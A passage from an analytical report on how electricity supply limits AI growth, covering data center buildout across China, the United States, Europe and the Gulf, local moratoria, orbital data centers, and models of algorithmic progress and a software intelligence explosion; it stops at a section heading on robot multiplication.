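Some of the demand behind these forecasts may never appear. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of gas plants that American developers plan to dedicate to data centers. At the Shackelford County ratio of generators to computers, these plants could support about 108 GW of computing without any power from the grid, which is more than Ostrovsky's high forecast for the whole country. The group counts another 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, partly to serve data centers.

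FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026), a market commentary, argues that many announced data centers won't be built, so makers of power equipment stand to gain less from the shortage than investors had thought. By early September, shares in five of these companies had fallen an average of 24 percent from their highs. They were still well above their January lows, so the fall is weak evidence of a glut.

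China has already built data centers that few people use. Palladium reports that a national program to move computing to the west of the country led to more than 500 announced projects, of which only 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Local publications say that about 80 percent of the new capacity is idle. Provinces built the centers partly to win subsidies and political standing, so the example is weak evidence about companies that already have customers waiting.

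Inflated plans can coexist with a real shortage, as in the interconnection queues. Demand for computers already in operation was strong in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Overbuilding is more likely toward the end of the decade, when plants that developers ordered during the shortage begin to open.

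### A one-year delay compared with slower growth

Suppose AI's power supply doubles every year and computation per watt rises by 40 percent a year. A power shortage could interrupt the doubling for a year, or it could permanently slow the growth of power to 30 percent a year. The table shows compute in each case as a multiple of its level at the end of 2026, with chips improving at the same rate throughout.

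| End of year | Power doubles yearly | No growth in power in 2027, then doubling | Power grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 2029 | 22 | 11 | 6.0 |
| 2030 | 61 | 31 | 11 |

The one-year delay leaves less compute than the permanent slowdown until the middle of 2028, but it never reduces compute by more than a factor of two. Better chips make up part of the lost time, so compute runs only about eight months behind schedule. This assumes that owners replace old chips while they wait for power. If they don't, they fall further behind at first.

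With the permanent slowdown, compute at the end of 2030 is 5.6 times lower than if power had kept doubling. Compute takes until late 2033 to reach the level that uninterrupted growth would have reached in 2030, and by the end of 2035 the gap would be about 48-fold. A late pipeline or transformer therefore matters much less than a lasting limit on how many turbines, transformers and power lines the industry can add each year.

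However, AI's power capacity is very unlikely to keep doubling each year until 2030, even if utilities could supply the power. If capacity grew by 85 percent in 2026, it would end the year at about 56 GW. Four more doublings would take it to about 900 GW. At $50 billion per GW, the final year's additions would cost about $22 trillion, or about a fifth of world output today. Money would limit growth long before then unless AI had already transformed the economy.

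If lack of money would have limited growth in power to 50 percent a year anyway, a power shortage that limited it to 30 percent would lower compute in 2030 by a factor of 1.8 instead of 5.6. The IEA's central case has growth of about 25 percent a year, which is close to the 30 percent rate.

The leading labs could avoid the slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic has since rented an entire data center from its competitor xAI. If the two labs started with 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute while power grew by 30 percent a year, they would need all of the world's AI compute in about two years.

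## Where data centers are built and who can build them

When a utility can't connect a new data center, the developer usually looks for another site. Over the past five years, this has pushed construction out of Dublin and northern Virginia toward places with more power, such as Texas and the Gulf states. But developers also need chips, which is the main reason China's huge supply of electricity hasn't put it ahead. Places with plenty of power can also become harder to build in, as Texas and the United Arab Emirates did in 2026.

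### New power in China, the United States and Europe

China's National Energy Administration reported about 429 GW of new generating capacity for 2024, including 277 GW of solar, 80 GW of wind and 54 GW of thermal plants, which mostly burn coal. The United States added about 39 GW that year, not counting batteries.

These totals exaggerate China's lead because Chinese solar panels average only about 14 percent of their rated output, compared with about 24 percent for American solar farms. If Chinese wind farms average 24 percent and thermal plants 50 percent, China's 2024 additions would generate an average of 93 GW and the American additions about 11 GW. This reduces China's lead from elevenfold to about eightfold.

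The table applies the same correction to the European Union, counting only wind and solar there. The table's prices follow an IEA comparison of what energy-intensive industries pay. The chip shares come from *Why America Wins*, an analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

| | Capacity added in 2024 | Average output of the additions | As a share of electricity use | Industrial price (US = 1) | Share of advanced AI chips, 2024 |
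|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 429 GW | 93 GW | 8% | 1.3 | 15% |
| United States | 39 GW | 11 GW | 2% | 1 | 75% |
| European Union | 78 GW | 11 GW | 4% | 2 | Part of the remaining 10% |

China added even more capacity in 2025, a total of 543 GW that included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to official figures in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of the country's capacity by the end of the year but only 22 percent of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). That implies an average capacity factor of about 16 percent, so the new wind and solar plants should produce about 70 GW on average. If the other 109 GW runs at half power, all the 2025 additions together would average about 125 GW.

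China's electricity use grew by much less than that. It rose 5 percent to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), or by about 56 GW on average. Older coal plants can therefore run less. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that thermal capacity still grew by 6 percent to just over 1,500 GW. These plants run at about 50 percent of their capacity, which leaves an average of 750 GW unused, 25 times what all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. China needs much of this capacity on hot summer evenings, but a few gigawatts of data centers would hardly strain it.

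Grid connections are slow in both the United States and Europe. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that data centers in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt, London and Amsterdam, wait seven to ten years on average to be connected. China publishes no comparable figure, but the mostly idle data centers in its western provinces suggest that chips and customers are scarcer there than buildings and power.

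### Whether power has given China a lead

Abundant power lets China use inefficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of the company's accelerators, uses about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as NVIDIA's equivalent. It also needs about twice as much wafer area and memory area for the same performance, according to AI Futures Project.

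Wafer supply is a much bigger problem for China than electricity. Huawei chips would need 2.3 GW to match a 1 GW data center full of NVIDIA chips, and the extra 1.3 GW is about 1 percent of the average output China added in 2025. But if each Huawei system needs twice the wafer area, a chip factory can supply only half as many systems. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that some Chinese provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips.

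The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces the controls strictly. Energy isn't a big obstacle for American companies in its scenario, because they need power only for the chips they can get. The group concedes that this depends on a takeoff in 2027 or 2028, and that a later one would favor China.

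Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks export controls haven't worked. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, even though the United States tightened its controls over that period.

Other measurements also show that the gap is short. The best model whose weights anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026.

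A gap of about three months is weaker evidence against export controls than Graylin suggests, because AI Futures Project predicted a gap of three to six months with the controls in place. It argued that a country with a fifth as much compute could stay that close because American chips are spread over many companies, so a Chinese national project could catch up by pooling the country's compute, and because research methods leak quickly between companies. The real gap may also be wider, since Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

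Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. If China had a model as good as the best American one but a fifth as many chips, it could run about a fifth as many automated researchers. This would be a serious handicap in a takeoff, and adding coal or solar power would not remove it.

The balance would change quickly if China got more chips. An AI industry that needed another 20 GW of power each year would take 16 percent of the average output China added in 2025, but nearly twice what the United States added in 2024. American companies would have to rely on spare grid capacity, on-site gas or sites abroad.

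Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers* that NVIDIA processors ended up in China despite a law against their sale there. The United States did permit exports of the H200, an improved H100, but China's government required companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold.

### The Gulf states and the Hormuz crisis

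The Gulf states offer developers cheap gas, strong sunlight and governments that can approve a large site quickly. In 2025 the UAE announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. Another Abu Dhabi project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW. Running the campus on solar power alone would take five such projects.

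The UAE still needed American permission to get the chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Some of the Gulf's money therefore pays for computers where power is harder to get than in the Gulf.

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target.

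The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several sites, according to people briefed on the plans. The officials are also considering air defenses, underground halls and blast-resistant concrete. The effect on cost and timing is unknown. Work continues on the first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose first 200 MW were still due in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

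The crisis also threatened the region's ability to invest, because Gulf states ship much of their oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June were more optimistic, saying major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The September plans support both views, since the UAE is changing where it builds without canceling the project.

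### From Dublin and Virginia to Texas

Data centers used about 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015. The grid operator, EirGrid, effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centers in 2022 and expected to keep it closed until 2028. Under rules Ireland's energy regulator set in December 2025, a large data center seeking a new grid connection must provide generation or storage to match its demand, and new Irish renewables must eventually cover 80 percent of the electricity it uses each year.

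Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers. In 2022 the local utility, Dominion Energy, told developers that its lines couldn't carry more load in part of Loudoun County, and by 2024 it was warning that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years for power. Developers looked for land in other states, especially Texas. Wells Fargo estimates that 27 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States is in Texas (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*).

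Texas then began to restrict data centers as well. The audit delayed grid connections in August, and in September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. He had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" less than a year earlier. In November he lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). The legislative session that could pass those laws ends in mid-2027.

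Some very large Texas sites are already under construction, including Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW project meant mostly for Anthropic, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). A ban on new permits wouldn't necessarily stop them, but it could disrupt sites that still need permits for later phases. The August audit could delay about 300 large data centers but doesn't cover many others, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026).

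### Local votes and moratoria

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026 and sided against the industry in 40. Ohio held 21 of these votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, enough for about 14,000 H100s, and five others banned all data centers. One of the five was Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 GW. Its voters also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project.

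Opponents of data centers object to water use, noise and tax breaks as well as power use. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers may cost $3.3 billion. In an exit poll reported by Stanciuc, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. A developer with its own gas plant avoids the wait for a grid connection but still faces local opposition, and the plant may give residents another reason to object.

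A ban in one town mostly moves a project to another, so statewide limits are more serious. In July, New York's governor ordered a year-long pause on building the largest data centers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

If those states stopped all construction for a year and no project moved elsewhere, the world would lose between 22 and 34 percent of that year's new AI capacity. This assumes that the United States builds between half and three-quarters of that capacity. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because existing projects would continue and some new ones would move. But a developer who moves has to apply for power again, and may have to wait in another long queue.

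On November 20, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, though he gave no details and hadn't yet discussed the idea with his staff, according to Rainey. Together with state moratoria, such a tax could reduce total data center construction rather than just move it elsewhere, because it would discourage companies from building abroad just as they lost sites at home.

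### Who can pay for their own power

A dedicated power plant adds about $5 billion, or 15 percent, to the cost of a 1 GW data center, so a company that can finance the computers can usually finance the plant. Smaller companies have difficulty because lenders and turbine makers want a customer with excellent credit, years before the site earns anything.

Small plants also need proportionally more spare equipment. The 200 MW site described by Pandey and colleagues has 35 percent more generating capacity than it uses. Under the same rule, a 10 MW site with 3 MW engines would need four running, one ready to start and one in maintenance. These six engines have a total capacity of 18 MW, 80 percent more than the site needs.

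Most universities don't need a power plant. The 1,456 H100s in France's Jean Zay supercomputer need about 2.5 MW, including cooling, which an ordinary grid connection can supply. That is far below the 25 MW limit in the Ohio bans and the 50 MW threshold in the federal orders on large users. Scarce power affects universities mainly by raising the price of renting chips, because large AI companies with unfinished sites also rent chips that are already running.

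Mid-sized companies are probably worst off. A new cloud company that wants 200 MW is large enough to face every queue and moratorium, but may be too small to order turbines on good terms. According to Bickerton, the investment firm Baird counts CoreWeave and Oracle among the cloud companies that a Texas moratorium could hurt. Companies that already hold permits and grid connections could gain, since their sites would become harder to copy. Several former bitcoin miners were able to enter the AI business because they had large grid connections before AI companies wanted them.

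Public projects are small by comparison. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At 1,750 to 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, all five would need 0.9 to 1.3 GW, about as much as the Stargate site at Abilene alone. Parts of Europe, such as the Nordic countries, have enough power available for sites of this size, so money and political agreement are likely to matter more than power supply.

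### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put computers in space to avoid the grid and local voters. A satellite that circles the Earth above the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, so it needs few batteries. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025. That month Google announced Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of laser-linked satellites carrying TPUs, and said it would launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

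Launching a data center into orbit on SpaceX's Starship would take the equivalent of about 85 kWh of electricity per kilogram, if the rocket carries 100 metric tons and SpaceX reuses every part of it. Each launch burns about 1,000 tons of methane with nearly 4,000 tons of liquid oxygen. The methane contains about 140 kWh per kilogram of payload, which a combined-cycle plant could turn into 66 kWh of electricity. Making the oxygen takes roughly another 20 kWh.

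A satellite that generates 50 watts per kilogram, counting its computers and radiators in its weight, produces 438 kWh per kilogram in a year of constant sunlight. It takes about ten weeks to generate as much energy as its launch used. The table compares this satellite with Starcloud's test satellite, assuming it could run its H100 at full power all year, and with SpaceX's target of 100 watts per kilogram.

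| Power per kilogram | Yearly output per kilogram | Launch payback | Weight of a 1 GW system | Launch cost at $200 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 watts | 105 kWh | 10 months | 83,000 tons | $17 billion |
| 50 watts | 438 kWh | 10 weeks | 20,000 tons | $4 billion |
| 100 watts | 876 kWh | 5 weeks | 10,000 tons | $2 billion |

Making the solar panels adds to the payback time. If making them takes 1 kWh per watt of capacity, as it does for panels on the ground, they generate that much energy in six weeks, because each watt in orbit produces 8.76 kWh a year. Panels for space probably take more energy to make, but even at five times as much, the total payback time for the middle case would be about nine months, less than the one year assumed for a solar farm on the ground. Energy return is therefore a poor argument against orbital data centers.

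Cooling is a more common objection, since space has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite has to radiate its heat, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A flat panel at 50°C gives off about 1,100 watts per square meter from both sides combined, before subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Earth and the sun. A 1 GW system would need at least 0.9 square kilometers of radiators, compared with more than 3 square kilometers of solar panels. At 5 kilograms per square meter, the radiators would weigh 4,500 tons, nearly a quarter of the total in the middle case. Cooling is possible, but it makes the target of 100 watts per kilogram much harder to reach.

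Cost is the stronger objection. Launching a 20,000-ton system into orbit at about $4,000 per kilogram, close to the list price of a Falcon 9 launch, would cost $80 billion, more than the whole data center costs on Earth. Google thinks prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Spread over five years, the launch would then cost about $800 per kilowatt a year, compared with $700 for electricity on the ground at $80 per MWh. So even if launch prices fell twentyfold, the launch alone would cost roughly as much as electricity on the ground, before counting the cost of the satellites or of chips that fail in orbit, where no technician can replace them.

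Launches would be a new bottleneck. Each gigawatt in the middle case would take 200 Starship flights, so adding 20 GW a year would take 11 flights a day. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025. According to Bickerton, SpaceX's own AI business was still looking at sites in Texas in July 2026 for a data center that could match or exceed the two it already has near Memphis.

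## How far AI capability can grow without more power

AI models could become much more capable even if the industry's power supply stopped growing. Training a leading model takes a small share of the electricity AI companies already use, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability several-fold each year. Researchers disagree about how long this could continue, because finding better methods takes computing power too.

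### From power to capability

Power affects capability through a chain of quantities that multiply together:

effective compute = power × time × operations per unit of energy × algorithmic efficiency

The first three terms give the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much more each operation achieves than it did with an earlier year's methods. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, effective compute doubles.

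A developer with a fixed power supply can therefore train better models by running training for longer, giving each training run a larger share of its chips, buying more efficient chips or improving its algorithms. Longer runs offer the least room for improvement. Many already last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects their length to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because methods improve so quickly that developers don't want to spend too long on one model.

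### The energy of one training run

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. It spends some of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 percent of that. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousandth of a TWh). Finishing it in three months would take about 32,000 chips drawing an average of 45 MW in total.

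This is about 0.06 percent of the electricity that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The Abilene site, which has the computing capacity of about a million H100s, could perform that many operations in three days if all its chips worked on the run at the same 40 percent utilization.

Most of the power at a gigawatt site therefore goes to other work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and serving users. Training now also includes reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text (pretraining). The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. Each attempt takes computation, much as answering a user does.

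Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may need more computation for the same result.

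### How fast algorithms improve

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in AI capability, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an outside study, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100 GWh to train today would take about 17 GWh in a year and about 3 GWh in two.

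The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI reports that estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold across families of models, and that other methods in the same paper give tenfold or twentyfold. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so researchers have few models to compare. Researchers also have to assume that all companies' methods are equally good at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

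Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on energy that the estimates leave out. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the small model, even though developers had to train the larger one first.

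Reinforcement learning has raised capability without better pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Reinforcement learning also uses electricity, but these gains didn't require a larger pretraining run.

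Pretraining has since sped up as well. The errors OpenAI's models make when predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that getting more from each computing operation explains a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

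### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

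The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation: Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress had a similar jump in 2024, roughly doubling in speed when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. If so, Anthropic's jump would be a single gain rather than the start of a feedback loop. Public capability scores fit this explanation, but METR also saw evidence that isn't public.

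How much power the extra speed needs depends on where it comes from. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) notes that METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause but not greater use of compute for research. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also gives them more chips to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli therefore attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to the extra research compute. This split assumes that the price of compute stays constant as a company buys more. If the price rises, AI's share is larger.

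### A takeoff on existing chips

The research organization Forethought argues that AI could improve rapidly without any new hardware. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run many copies of it on the chips it already has. The copies would find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or smarter copies, and these would find further improvements. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

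The process could also slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If automated researchers do all the work and their output grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, each later doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and the company achieves five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in 17 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same improvement takes more than 15 years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

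Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a takeoff requires that two separate returns both exceed 1. Greater efficiency gives a company more automated researchers, but their progress is limited if people still have to do some of the tasks. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but a fixed number of chips must then be divided among them.

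He puts the return for capability at 3.45 and the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. A software takeoff occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but occurred in 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest. His model covers the compute needed to run automated researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments.

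### Whether experiments would hold it back

New algorithms have to be tested, and tests use chips. If a thousand automated researchers share the compute that a hundred people used before, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli reports that one Anthropic employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, using staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if a company can largely replace compute with more researchers, and zero if the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

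The two estimates support opposite conclusions. Counting raw compute gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that more researchers can make up for scarce chips. Counting the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The second estimate is so low because the cost of large experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies did not replace experiments with researchers.

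The second result is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This made the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

A middle position may be more realistic. Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

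speed of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, making researchers 3.5 times as productive doubles the speed of progress. METR (2026) guesses the same ratio. Ten times the labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor about 13 times. Under this model, a shortage of compute wastes much of the extra labor but never stops progress.

Smaller experiments would ease the shortage. Testing an idea in a full training run of 10^26 operations would take 100 GWh, about four days of a 1 GW site's power. The site could run about 240 tests a day if each were a thousandth of that size. Automated researchers might be better than people at choosing which ideas to test and at predicting from small runs how those ideas will perform in large ones. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but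 don't look good at large scale".

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Some algorithms also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments included no runs near that size.

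If most past progress came from scaling up a few such designs, algorithmic progress would slow when training runs stopped growing. Estimates of r based on past progress would then be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, and training runs don't grow enormously in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a new model with three times as much compute as its last one and finds a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. It would have found a 2.5-fold gain if it had tested the new algorithms with the old amount of compute.

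Because r depends on growth rates, even that difference lowers it by about a quarter in Davidson's example. The same reduction would bring Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency down from 1.07 to about 0.8, which is too low to sustain the takeoff. The real correction could be smaller or larger, and the AI companies have the data needed to calculate it.

Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of recent progress, partly because capability rose over a year in which training compute grew little. Developers might therefore keep improving models on the same chips by writing better practice problems for reinforcement learning.

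### Two years without new power

Suppose the power available to AI stopped growing for two years, but companies kept replacing old chips and computation per watt rose by 40 percent a year. The table compares the effective compute of the largest training runs at the end of that period. In the first row, the power used by these runs keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, the historical rate Epoch AI found. The cases are illustrative and calculated from these growth rates, with each quantity starting at 1.

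| Case | Power | Chips | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power keeps growing, algorithms improve sixfold a year | 4.8 | 2 | 36 | 340 |
| No new power, algorithms improve sixfold a year | 1 | 2 | 36 | 70 |
| No new power, too few experiments, algorithms improve twofold a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| No new power, software takeoff with r = 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 150 | 290 |

The freeze would leave companies about six months behind if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, but more than 15 months behind if a shortage of experiments cut algorithmic progress to twofold a year. Growth in power therefore matters more because it supports research than because it allows larger individual training runs.

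In the software takeoff, algorithms improve at the usual rate at first, then each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. After two years, effective compute is almost as high as it would be with growing power and ordinary research. More power would still take a software takeoff further, because it would allow more automated researchers and more experiments.

If compute and researchers were strict complements, the software takeoff would be impossible and the third row would be the most likely of the frozen cases. Under the middle position, the outcome would fall between the second and third rows, unless there were enough automated researchers to make up for the missing compute. The middle position seems the best guess from the evidence so far, because compute clearly constrains research at Anthropic, but the only estimate in which extra researchers are useless rests on an assumed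 ratio.

A company could partly offset a freeze in its power supply by moving chips from serving customers to research. If a third of its power goes to serving users and a third to experiments, ending service would free enough power to double the compute for experiments. The leading companies could also keep taking a larger share of the world's compute.

Progress could also jump when power began to grow again. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a proposed cap on how good pretrained models may become. They argue that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the cap lasted and catch up quickly once it ended. A power freeze would have a similar but weaker effect. Companies could use most new algorithms immediately, but those that work best in large training runs would help only once larger runs became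 possible. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

### More capable models, but fewer of them

Running AI takes electricity too, so a power shortage could limit how much people use AI even while the best models keep improving. A company can train a model once and then run any number of copies, but each copy needs chips and electricity while it runs.

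Our World in Data cites 50 watt-hours per request for an AI agent that reasons at length. An AI worker making ten such requests an hour would draw 500 watts on average, so 1 GW could run two million of these workers. Matching the total hours of the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers, at 40 hours a week each, would take an average of about 430 GW, which is 14 times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw.

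Automating AI research would take far fewer AI workers than automating a large share of the world's work. Ten thousand automated researchers would draw 5 MW at 500 watts each, or 500 MW if each used a hundred times as much. A company with a few gigawatts could run them and still have most of its power left for experiments. A power shortage is therefore much more likely to prevent the broader automation than to stop a leading company from automating its research.

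Better algorithms would also let each AI worker run on less power, although the estimates of sixfold yearly progress are for training and may not apply to use. Some recent gains have instead increased the power needed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that developers have improved results on hard problems by letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. With a fixed power supply, a company that offered longer reasoning would have to serve fewer requests.

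The shortage would probably lead to higher prices and tighter usage limits for customers. The company would also have to choose between serving them and supporting its own researchers. Each gigawatt it moved from customers to experiments would cost it at least the $10–12 billion a year it could earn by renting out the computers, money it would need to buy chips once more power became available.

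## Energy limits on an automated industrial economy

If AI and robots could do all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, they could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants those robots need. Physical production might then grow very fast, which forecasters call an industrial explosion. Rapid AI growth driven by better software could happen on existing chips, but an industrial explosion would need more energy with every doubling. With current solar panels and a two-year delay between spending energy on a plant and getting power from it, an economy running on its own energy could double no faster than once every 1.6 years.

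### How fast robots could multiply

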